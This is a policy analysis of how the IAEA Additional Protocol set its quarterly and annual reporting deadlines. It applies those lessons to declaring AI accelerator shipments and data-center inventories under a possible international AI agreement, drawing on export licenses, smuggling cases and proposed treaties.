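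| Quarterly export report | 45 days | 60 days | 105 days | 60 and 151 days |

Of the 212-day difference between the average lags, the shorter reporting period for exports accounts for 137 days and the tighter deadline for the other 75. If governments had 135 days to prepare export reports too, the average lag for exports would be 180 days. If they had only 60 days to prepare the annual update, its average lag would fall to 242 days. Changing the deadline can therefore change the lag substantially without changing the number of reports.

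### What the Agency first asked for in 1992

Almost everything known about the negotiation of these schedules comes from Rosenthal and colleagues, who cite the meeting records paragraph by paragraph. The US Department of Energy paid for their history, and the United States was the protocol's strongest supporter, so the history could favor the American view. However, *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, praised it for reporting what a wide range of governments had said, though this judgment was based on reading only parts of it.

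In January 1992, the Agency's staff proposed much more than export reports. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a plan under which states with comprehensive safeguards agreements would report their stocks and domestic production of sensitive equipment by location, along with all exports and imports. Other states would report their trade in this equipment with those states. The Agency would match exports against imports, then check that the equipment had arrived, had been installed, and was still in use as declared.

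With these figures, the Agency could have kept accounts for centrifuge rotors and other equipment much as it does for nuclear material. No later proposal for equipment went as far.

The plan met resistance at once. After an informal briefing on 5 February, Director General Hans Blix asked the Board to postpone any decision on verification and to extend the reporting to all states, including those with nuclear weapons. At the Board's meeting later that month, Russia supported the reports but not physical checks on equipment. Canada opposed reporting production, and the United States opposed reporting either production or stocks. Japan rejected the whole equipment proposal because it would require significant changes to national laws. India said it would be difficult to get information from commercial manufacturers. France was more favorable and suggested verifying equipment during routine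 inspections, as long as the checks were neither exhaustive nor systematic.

Blix responded to complaints about cost by asking what price governments were prepared to pay for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small. His staff nevertheless dropped the most expensive parts. Their next paper on equipment, dated 18 May 1992, covered only exports and imports and did not provide for routine verification. It also contained the schedule the protocol uses today. States would report each transfer within 60 days of the end of the quarter in which it occurred, or earlier if a safeguards agreement required it.

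The paper contains the earliest mention of the quarterly schedule in this history. Rosenthal and colleagues quote it without explaining the choice of quarters over months or years.

### The voluntary reporting scheme

Many Board members liked the idea of reporting trade when they discussed it in June 1992, but some had reservations about imports. The Board asked for a revision and agreed that willing states could start reporting in the meantime. By February 1993, the staff had narrowed the request again. They still thought reports of equipment imports would be valuable, but they saw an emerging consensus only on reporting exports and imports of nuclear material and exports of listed equipment.

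The Board accepted the scheme in February 1993. Sweden wanted a one-year trial and Egypt a two-year one. China, Mexico and Algeria objected to the name "universal reporting system" because participation was voluntary, and the chairman settled on "reporting scheme". The account of this decision by Rosenthal and colleagues does not mention a reporting interval, so it is unclear whether governments that joined in 1993 were promising quarterly reports or reports at no set interval.

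In February 1995, the Agency's staff returned to the subject of domestic production and asked for the names of known manufacturers of major nuclear equipment. That May, they concluded that they would seek both this information and the trade reports through new legal authority. The request eventually became the annual declaration of Annex I manufacturing, which kept a reduced version of the 1992 production proposal but not the proposal to report stocks of equipment.

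### The annual draft of 1996

The staff's draft of the protocol, which went to the Board in May 1996, set a single deadline of 31 March for nearly all reporting. By that date, each state would update its description of sites, research, manufacturing, mines and plans for the previous calendar year. It would also report that year's trade in listed equipment by then, since the staff had dropped their own quarterly schedule.

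Committee 24 first met from 2 to 4 July 1996, with 61 states and two intergovernmental organizations present, as the IAEA told its General Conference the following year. By the time the committee finished in April 1997, the dates looked quite different:

| Information | Draft of May 1996 | Final protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on sites, research, manufacturing, mines and plans | 31 March | 15 May |
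| Trade in unrefined uranium and thorium for non-nuclear purposes | 31 March | 15 May |
| Exports of listed equipment and material | 31 March | 60 days after each quarter |
| Moving waste on which safeguards have ended | 180 days before the move | 15 May of the following year |
| Processing such waste further | 180 days before processing | 180 days before processing |

Equipment exports were the only item that the final text moved to a faster schedule. Under the draft, the average reporting lag would have been 272 days for both exports and updates. The final text cut it to 105 days for exports and lengthened it to 317 days for updates. The draft would have had governments give six months' warning before moving waste, but the final text lets them report the move as much as 499 days afterward.

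For example, the final protocol required Ruritania to report the three lasers it exported on 15 May 2001 within 106 days. The draft would have allowed 320 days, until 31 March 2002. If the Agency had then asked the importing state to confirm the sale, the answer might have arrived more than a year after the lasers left. The change matters much less for goods exported late in the year. A December shipment must be reported by about 1 March under the final text, only a month earlier than under the draft.

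The change was probably deliberate. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, attributes the negotiation's speed to the relatively complete draft it started from. Someone probably had to ask for a different export schedule, and the other delegations had to accept it. But the chapter on exports by Rosenthal and colleagues doesn't identify who asked or why. It leaves the due dates to a separate volume that reviews the protocol article by article.

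### Licenses, exports or imports

The records cover what governments should report in much more detail. Under the 1996 draft, governments would report the export licenses they had approved and, "where available", information on actual exports and imports. Licensed goods may leave months later or not at all, so a list of licenses gives earlier but less certain information than a list of shipments.

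Suppose Ruritania had licensed the lasers on 1 February 2001. A quarterly report of licenses would have been due on 30 May, 91 days before the report of the actual export. That was still 15 days after the lasers left, too late to help anyone stop them. Under the draft's annual schedule, reporting licenses would have lost most of its advantage, because a license approved in February would not have been reported until the following March.

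Governments took many positions, and some changed theirs as the talks went on:

| What states should report | Who argued for it |
|---|---|
| License approvals | Spain, July 1996 |
| Nothing on imports | Germany, Egypt, Switzerland and Spain, in written proposals after the July meetings; Canada, October 1996 |
| Actual exports and imports, as more important than licenses | China, with support from Iran, October 1996 |
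| Both licenses and actual exports | The United Kingdom, Nigeria, the United States, Canada and New Zealand, January 1997 |
| Imports, without waiting for a request | Austria, the Czech Republic and Australia, January 1997 |
| Confirmation of an import when the Agency asks | Germany, the United States, Canada, Brazil, the Netherlands, Denmark, France, Greece and Slovakia, January 1997 |

China argued that an approved license does not show that anything was exported. Austria said that the Agency would need to know what happened to the goods after they arrived. The Agency's staff wanted all of this information, including licenses that governments had refused, but when pressed they said that actual exports were more useful than licenses.

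The compromise drew on a 1992 European Community suggestion that exporting governments send license information to both the Agency and the receiving state, so that the Agency could ask the receiving state to confirm delivery. The final protocol kept the confirmation on request but dropped the license information and the copy to the receiving state. It also lets a state give the "expected date" of an export. That phrase is a trace of the earlier drafts, since it fits a license better than a shipment.

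This dispute may have affected the schedule. Once the committee had decided that states would report actual exports, the Agency could no longer learn of a sale before it happened, and more frequent reports would have made up for some of the loss. This is a guess, because none of the arguments that Rosenthal and colleagues record in this dispute mentions how often states should report.

### A schedule left over from 1992

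The simplest explanation for quarterly export reports is that the negotiators reused an existing schedule, and the documents support part of this explanation. The final protocol has the same quarterly interval and 60-day deadline as the paper of May 1992, and it is unlikely that both match by coincidence. In October 1996, the Agency's staff also told the committee that they wanted to make the voluntary scheme a legal obligation, while allowing for the difficulties some states were having with their reports.

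But the same staff had proposed annual reports in between, so the quarterly schedule did not pass directly from one text to the next. The committee must have gone back to the earlier formula or to the practice of governments that were already reporting voluntarily, though we can only infer which. Reuse may explain where the committee found the quarterly schedule, but not why it wanted more frequent reports for exports or why the staff had picked quarters in 1992.

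### Goods that are harder to trace later

An exported laser may have passed through two dealers by the time an annual update arrives, whereas a building is usually still there. An export report is most useful while the exporter still remembers the customer and the goods are still at the reported address. Shortening the average lag by 167 days could significantly help an analyst trace a shipment from one company to the next.

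This is a reasonable argument for quarterly reports, but nothing in the available records shows that the committee relied on it. Austria's remark about what happens after arrival comes closest, but it concerned what importers should report, not how often. The argument also fits poorly with the committee's decision to reject routine reports from importers, which would have helped trace goods at least as much as faster reports from exporters.

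The argument also applies beyond exports. A company can move the machines out of a small centrifuge workshop in a few weeks, but the government has until the following May to declare the workshop. The annual update covers the whole calendar year, so it will show that the workshop existed, but inspectors who go there may find the machines gone.

### What the Agency already knew about sites

By 1997, the Agency had faster sources of information about nuclear sites than the annual update. One was early design information, which it had obtained without a protocol. Before 1992, a state had to send the design of a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could spend years building a plant before it had to tell the Agency.

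In November 1991, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Agency's staff proposed that states provide this information much earlier. They wanted to make it harder for a state to get a facility ready for operation without being noticed, to remove doubts about whether the state intended to put it under safeguards, and to give inspectors more time to plan. Germany, Cuba, Canada and Egypt replied that it would be hard to decide what information was relevant so early in a project. Bulgaria noted that foreign companies sometimes designed the facilities and would have to agree to share the information. India and Zaire thought that details from the earliest stages would be too trivial to be worth collecting.

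Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested that states provide the information in stages, and the rule that the Board approved in February 1992 requires this. A state tells the Agency about a new facility as soon as it decides to build or authorizes construction, then sends more detail as the project develops. It must complete a design questionnaire, based on preliminary plans, at least 180 days before construction starts. The rule is called "modified Code 3.1", after its place in the subsidiary arrangements, the detailed instructions that accompany a safeguards agreement. Mayhew (2023) includes it among the measures that the Agency could introduce before the Additional Protocol existed.

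For new facilities, the questionnaire deadline matters much more than the timing of the annual update. Ruritania plans to start building its first reactor at Calorica by February 2005. It would have to complete the questionnaire by early August 2004, while an annual update on construction in 2005 would not be due until May 2006.

The Agency also receives regular accounts of the nuclear material at each facility. Under the standard comprehensive agreement, a state reports changes in this material within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, which is faster than the quarterly export report. Inspectors also visit the main facilities. In late 1996, while the committee was still negotiating, the IAEA wrote that it had begun taking environmental samples and making unannounced inspections under its existing authority.

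The annual site declaration mostly adds information about buildings without nuclear material. In their 1996 explanation of the draft, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, the staff wrote that the design questionnaire already covered buildings with nuclear material and that the new declaration was for the rest of the site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also finds that safeguards at declared facilities are fairly similar with and without a protocol, because the protocol mainly aims to find undeclared ones. A workshop or a store next to a reactor can matter, as it did in Iraq, but the Agency does not need the annual update to learn that the reactor exists.

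The documents show that the Agency had other information about sites, but not that this persuaded anyone to accept annual updates. The committee did use similar reasoning to decide what states should declare. It left decontaminating spent-fuel flasks out of Annex I after the Agency's staff agreed that this almost always happened on sites that states already had to report.

The explanation also covers only sites. A laboratory that studies centrifuges without uranium, or a factory that makes rotor tubes, may have no design questionnaire, no material accounts and no routine inspections. The protocol gave the Agency its first regular information about many such places, yet the committee still chose annual reporting for them.

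### Sparing governments the work

The reason for the annual updates is the best documented. When the staff explained the 1996 draft, they described the requested information as a reasonable balance between its benefits and the cost of regularly providing and using it. Almost all of it could change, so they expected states to update it once a year, except for extra operational information about facilities, which states would update more often if they agreed to.

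The workload favors annual updates. Ruritania's first annual update consists of ten declarations. On a quarterly schedule, it would prepare forty a year. With only 60 days for each set, its safeguards office would spend about two-thirds of the year on these declarations, and many of them would contain only "No change".

More frequent updates would also have had little value for some of the information, because the committee had agreed that it did not have to be precise. During the talks on manufacturing, the United States wanted figures that would reveal a large gap between a factory's capacity and its output. Germany said order-of-magnitude estimates would be enough. The chairman replaced the request for annual production and capacity with a request for a description of the "scale of operations". If a state only has to give a factory's approximate size, three more reports a year will rarely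 add new information.

Export reports are shorter, and the government often has most of the information in its licensing files. Quarterly reporting is therefore less of a burden for exports than for sites, but this is also an inference. The staff had considered the same work in 1996 and proposed annual reports for both.

The evidence suggests that annual reporting became the normal schedule because of the effort involved in reporting, and that the exception for exports came from the 1992 paper. The most plausible motive for the exception is the wish to trace goods while they are still easy to find, but this motive also has the least support in the records.

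### Exports that states report only once a year

It is tempting to reduce the timetable to a rule: report flows every quarter and stocks every year. A flow is something that happens over a period, such as a shipment, and a stock is what exists on a given date, such as the buildings on a site. The rule fits the protocol's two best-known reports but few of the others:

| Information | Type | Schedule | Does the rule fit? |
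|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of Annex II items | Flow | Quarterly | Yes |
| Buildings on nuclear sites | Stock | Annual | Yes |
| Stocks of unrefined uranium and thorium | Stock | Annual | Yes |
| Exports and imports of unrefined uranium and thorium for non-nuclear purposes | Flow | Annual | No |
| Production of uranium and thorium | Flow | Annual | No |
| Movements of waste outside safeguards | Flow | Annual | No |
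| Imports of Annex II items | Flow | Only on request | No |

Uranium exports are the clearest exception. Suppose a ship leaves Ruritania on 1 January carrying two materials to the same country, 40 tons of graphite for a reactor and 12 tons of uranium in a compound for making paint. Ruritania has to report the graphite by 30 May, 149 days after the ship left, but it has until 15 May of the following year, 499 days after the ship left, to report the uranium.

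The 1996 draft already had annual reports for uranium exports, but it covered only individual shipments above the limit. A later rule added up small shipments to the same country over a year. Under that rule, a government may not know until December that it has to report a January shipment. This is a possible reason for annual reporting, but it can't be the original one. Graphite and heavy water also have limits that apply over 12 months, and states still report them quarterly.

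The uranium's purpose probably matters more. The annual report covers only uranium for non-nuclear purposes, and ten tons for a paint factory may seem less urgent than a centrifuge rotor. But France told the Board in 1992 that events in Iraq might have been avoided if the Agency had received reports on transfers, production and stocks of uranium concentrates.

Urgency does not fully explain the timetable. A government must include the export of even a single rotor tube in its next quarterly report, but it can wait until the annual update to declare a new factory that makes rotor tubes for domestic customers.

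## What is already reported about AI chip shipments and data centers

No treaty requires states to declare AI accelerators or data centers to an international body. But governments already collect some of the information such declarations would contain, to enforce export controls and save energy, and companies and researchers publish more. The United States is an important source of shipment data because its export controls also apply to many advanced chips made in foreign factories. The European Union requires annual reports on data centers, but they don't include chip counts.

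### Licenses for 879,000 chips

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chair of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, published license records for AI chips bound for China. The government normally keeps such records confidential, but Mast used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also collects American companies' nuclear export forms, issued the licenses.

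Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names these buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
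| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

These add up to 572,000, which leaves about 307,000 for other buyers. The AMD chips for ByteDance and Tencent are listed under subsidiaries, one of which, Oriental Power Holdings, doesn't have Tencent in its name. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) correctly gives Tencent 150,000 chips, but an analyst searching the records for "Tencent" might find only half of them.

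The records, dated 11 May 2026, mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip to China had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Nvidia has also said that it stopped shipping the H200 to China despite having some licenses. An estimate of how many chips China had received, if based on the approvals, would have been too high by hundreds of thousands. China pointed out in 1996 that nuclear export licenses also do not show how much was shipped.

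BIS has considered these sales case by case since January 2026. Applicants must show that the exports won't reduce supply for American customers, that the buyer has compliance and screening procedures, and that the chips have passed independent testing in the United States. These conditions all apply before shipment, so BIS can't use them to learn where the chips are a year later.

### What exporters tell the US government

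Exporters normally have to file an electronic record with customs before controlled goods leave the United States. The record includes the recipient, quantity, value and export-control category. For most cargo, the exporter must file at least 24 hours before loading a ship or two hours before a flight. The IAEA, by contrast, may wait months for a nuclear export report.

But many shipments never pass through US customs. Factories in Taiwan make many of Nvidia's chips and servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia may need a US license, but it doesn't produce a US customs record. For these shipments, BIS has to rely on license applications, company reports and information from other governments.

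The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and will give the agency more information about chip exports. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule exempts recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license for each shipment, and the reports would give BIS a record of the chips.

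The license requirement also applies to transfers within each of the five countries, which nuclear export reports don't cover.

The rule also covers who uses the chips. Since 2009, BIS had held that selling access to computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company could rent chips in a foreign data center even if it couldn't buy them. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than a certain amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

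The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several buildings.

The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. The applications could give BIS a partial list of foreign data centers with large Chinese customers, which it could not get from shipment reports alone. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, doesn't need a license.

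BIS also gets information from chip factories, at the start of the supply chain. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) aimed to improve their reporting on transactions with newer customers that might pose a higher risk of diversion.

Some countries along the route keep their own records. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether chips brought in by the company Speedmatrix had later left lawfully. To find out, officials need records of arrivals and departures, and a way to check whether any missing chips are still in Malaysia.

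### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check where exported chips are after delivery. In mid-November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The department could choose among several methods, including on-site inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips.

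Location signals usually depend on timing. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. This can show that a chip is still near Singapore and not in Beijing, but it can't identify the building.

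The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The bill's closest equivalent to a data-center inventory is its option for "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment out first. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants random or very short-notice inspections. The quoted definition doesn't rule these out, so the Commerce Department could choose them. The audits would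 cover only exported chips, so they would leave out data centers in the United States.

Roll Call (2026) reported that the same committee had already voted 42–2 in January for another of Mast's bills. That bill would require licenses to export certain chips, re-export them or transfer them within a country.

### Sales figures and customs statistics

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, usually within a month of the quarter's end, which is faster than governments report nuclear exports to the IAEA. But the figures are in dollars, and the chips may not go to the customer's country. In the financial year ending in January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18 percent of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent. Many customers handle their invoices there and have the products delivered elsewhere.

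Turning revenue into a number of chips requires an estimate of the average price. If a company sold $30 billion worth of accelerators in a quarter, that would be 1.2 million chips at an average of $25,000 each, or about 860,000 at $35,000. Public accounts can therefore give a rough worldwide total, but they can't reveal a few thousand missing chips.

Customs statistics record countries and dates, but international product codes have no separate category for AI accelerators. A server with eight of them falls under the same broad heading as an office computer. As with nuclear equipment, the statistics can help identify where to look, but they can't show how many accelerators arrived.

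### Fake equipment for an American inspector

The US government accuses three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, of helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) describes prosecutors' claim that the group used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector.

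If the accusation is true, an inspector who only counted servers could have confirmed a false inventory. Checking serial numbers would help, but smugglers could move the labels onto the fake machines. A better check would be to choose servers at random, switch them on and read the identifying data from their chips.

In other cases, the quantities are in servers. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and employees of Super Micro, over the alleged illegal sale of 130 B300 servers to Chinese customers. At the usual eight accelerators per server, that is 1,040. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes records from five American prosecutions that mention companies that appeared legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia, relabeled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

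In 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in deals worth about $390 million. The country's law minister said an anonymous tip had prompted the investigation. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the authorities then had to find out whether Malaysia was their final destination. An accurate report of the export to Malaysia would not have answered that question.

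Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

### The European Union's data-center reports

Under the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, operators must report each year on any data center whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. A 2024 regulation lists the information they must send to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024. Since 2025, reports have been due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year. The Additional Protocol's annual update has the same deadline and reporting period, apparently by coincidence, so the lag in EU reporting can also reach 499 days.

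The threshold is low enough to cover fairly small AI data centers. Nvidia's H100 is an earlier accelerator with about the same computing speed as the H200, and a server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. A data center that contained only these servers would reach 500 kilowatts with about 390 H100s.

Operators report the installed power of their computing equipment, the total capacity of their servers and storage, floor area, energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. These figures do not include the number of accelerators. A site with 50 megawatts of installed computing equipment might contain almost 40,000 H100s or none.

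The reports have other limits as a source for an AI agreement. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, and the European Commission publishes the database's figures only as totals for groups of data centers. But the system shows that many private operators, spread over thousands of kilometers, can report on the same form by the same deadline. It also gives national authorities a list of sites, which the parties to an AI agreement could use to decide where to ask about chips.

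### American and Chinese counterparts

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have been much closer to an inventory of AI data centers. It would have applied to American companies with a cluster of machines, connected by fast network links, that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s.

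Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they had such a cluster or planned to acquire one within six months. The notifications would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, the same deadlines that BIS sets for nuclear exporters. BIS would then have sent the company questions. The executive order behind the proposal also called for reports of the location and total computing power of each large cluster. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

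Chinese officials publish national totals for computing capacity, which they put at 280 exaflops at the end of 2024, including 90 for AI. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, but the number of chips needed to reach it depends on the precision of the operations. Ninety exaflops is equivalent to about 91,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or about 1.3 million at ordinary 32-bit precision, where the chip is much slower. Two countries with identical equipment could therefore declare capacities that differ by a factor of about 15 if they hadn't agreed on the precision. Counting chips by model avoids this problem.

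### Counting data centers from outside

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, tries to identify large computing clusters without access to official declarations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, describes a dataset of 500 systems compiled from public information. They estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset, and China had about 15 percent. If Chinese companies publish less about their clusters, China's true share could be higher.

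The largest system in the dataset was Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis. In March 2025 it had about 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts of power, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Analysts can use such a ratio to estimate the number of chips at another site from its power supply.

Epoch also studies the largest data centers with satellite images and building permits. Its analysts can estimate a site's power capacity from the cooling equipment outside, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. For example, a new site that appears to have enough cooling for 150 megawatts could hold about 100,000 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The actual number could be much lower if the owner was still waiting for servers, and newer chips might use more power each, so fewer would fit.

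Images can appear within days or weeks of a change at the site, long before a declaration due the following May. They are most useful for finding large campuses, which have visible cooling and electrical equipment. A thousand accelerators in an existing office building or factory would be much harder to find.

### What proposed AI agreements would have states declare

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements combine a record of chips with a way to check what the chips are doing. An influential early example is Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Under his scheme, a verifier would track advanced chips and their owners from the factory onward. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the AI model it was training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Shavit calculated how large the sample would have to be to catch a forbidden training run. His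 calculations concern how often to inspect chips, which is a separate question from how often states should send declarations.

Fist and Grunewald proposed a more limited system in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). The US government would keep a registry of exported chips and their owners, and inspectors would visit a random sample to check whether the chips were at their registered locations. This is a national export-control system, but an international body could use the same method. The random visits are an important difference from the Additional Protocol, whose negotiators rejected random selection.

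Later work has focused on detecting violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys methods ranging from inspecting data centers to monitoring chip production. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology.

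*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Baker had earlier studied nuclear verification as a precedent for AI treaties, but this paper is mainly about monitoring how states use their chips, not when they should make declarations. Several of the methods would produce information continuously, so they might reduce the need for frequent declarations from sites that have them. They would do less to find chips that a state had never declared.

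MIRI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has a draft treaty that is much more specific about declarations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and they cite the IAEA's safeguards among their precedents. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so it would cover a cluster of three servers with eight H100s each, but not a cluster of two.

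States would move all these clusters to declared facilities and give a new international body a register of the clusters' locations and chips, including serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and notify the body before moving chips, even within the country. For example, if a Ruritanian cloud company wanted to move three servers to another data center across town, its government would have to notify the body first. The Additional Protocol doesn't require quarterly updates on sites or advance notice of equipment exports.

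## Choosing schedules for accelerator shipments and data-center inventories

Before setting deadlines for governments to declare their AI accelerators to an international agency, a treaty's designers would have to decide what counts as a shipment, who reports it and the smallest number of chips that must be reported. The Additional Protocol settles these points for nuclear equipment, but some of its rules would work badly for chips.

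### What counts as a shipment

Under the Additional Protocol, a state reports the equipment it exports. The same rule for accelerators would make Taiwan responsible for much of the reporting. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the industry's supply chain, cites a 2021 estimate that 92 percent of leading-edge chip fabrication takes place there. It puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working accelerator, at about 90 percent. Most governments don't recognize Taiwan as a state, so it might be unable to join a treaty containing this rule. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the Agency and the United States.

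An exports-only rule would also leave out accelerators that stay in the country where they were made. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend accelerators to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Under such a rule, China could install any number of Chinese-made Ascends without having to file an export report.

Counting sales instead of exports creates a different gap, because some companies design accelerators for their own use. Google holds around 25 percent of all AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three quarters of that comes from its own TPUs, which therefore make up nearly a fifth of the total. Whether their delivery to Google counts as a sale could depend on the wording of Google's contract with its supplier.

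A physical definition avoids both gaps. An accelerator would enter the records when it leaves the packaging plant, and each later move to another company or site would count as a shipment, even if it crossed no border and nobody paid for it. Published proposals contain similar ideas. Sastry and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that producers, sellers and resellers report transfers of advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction with the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. Scher and colleagues propose that domestic moves require 14 days' notice and the agency's approval.

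Reporting every domestic move could create a lot of paperwork, since a cloud company may send faulty chips away for repair every week. The treaty could exempt moves within a site and let companies report repairs as a quarterly total, as long as chips out for repair stay in their owner's inventory.

Governments also need a common unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one Nvidia GB200 accelerator as about 2.5 H100s, based on 8-bit calculations. Counting each model separately prevents a state from hiding two missing GB200s by declaring five extra H100s, which it could do if states declared only total computing power.

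### Who reports

Exporting states report equipment exports to the IAEA, but importing states report them only if the IAEA asks. An AI agreement could require both states to report every shipment, because a few companies handle most of the chips. *Artificial Intelligence* estimates that one company supplies about 86 percent of accelerators and that three companies share the market for the high-speed memory accelerators need. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

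Companies between the chipmaker and the final buyer are harder to cover. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its records may not show where a chip ends up. Suppose it sends 8,000 accelerators to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds 1,000 servers, sells 400 to a cloud company in Japan and sends 600 to a distributor in Malaysia. Nvidia can report 8,000 chips going to Taiwan, and the server maker can report 3,200 going to Japan and 4,800 to Malaysia. Only the distributor knows who bought those 4,800 chips. If it has no duty to report, the records won't show where they went next.

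Each company in the chain would therefore have to report what it sends on, and each recipient would have to confirm what arrived. The confirmation can be simple, because if both sides list serial numbers, a computer can match the lists and find any chips that only one side reported.

### How few chips are worth reporting

Requiring inventories only from data centers that the agency can find for itself could leave out many smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect data centers of more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection is much harder below that size. The paper cites an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel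 or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

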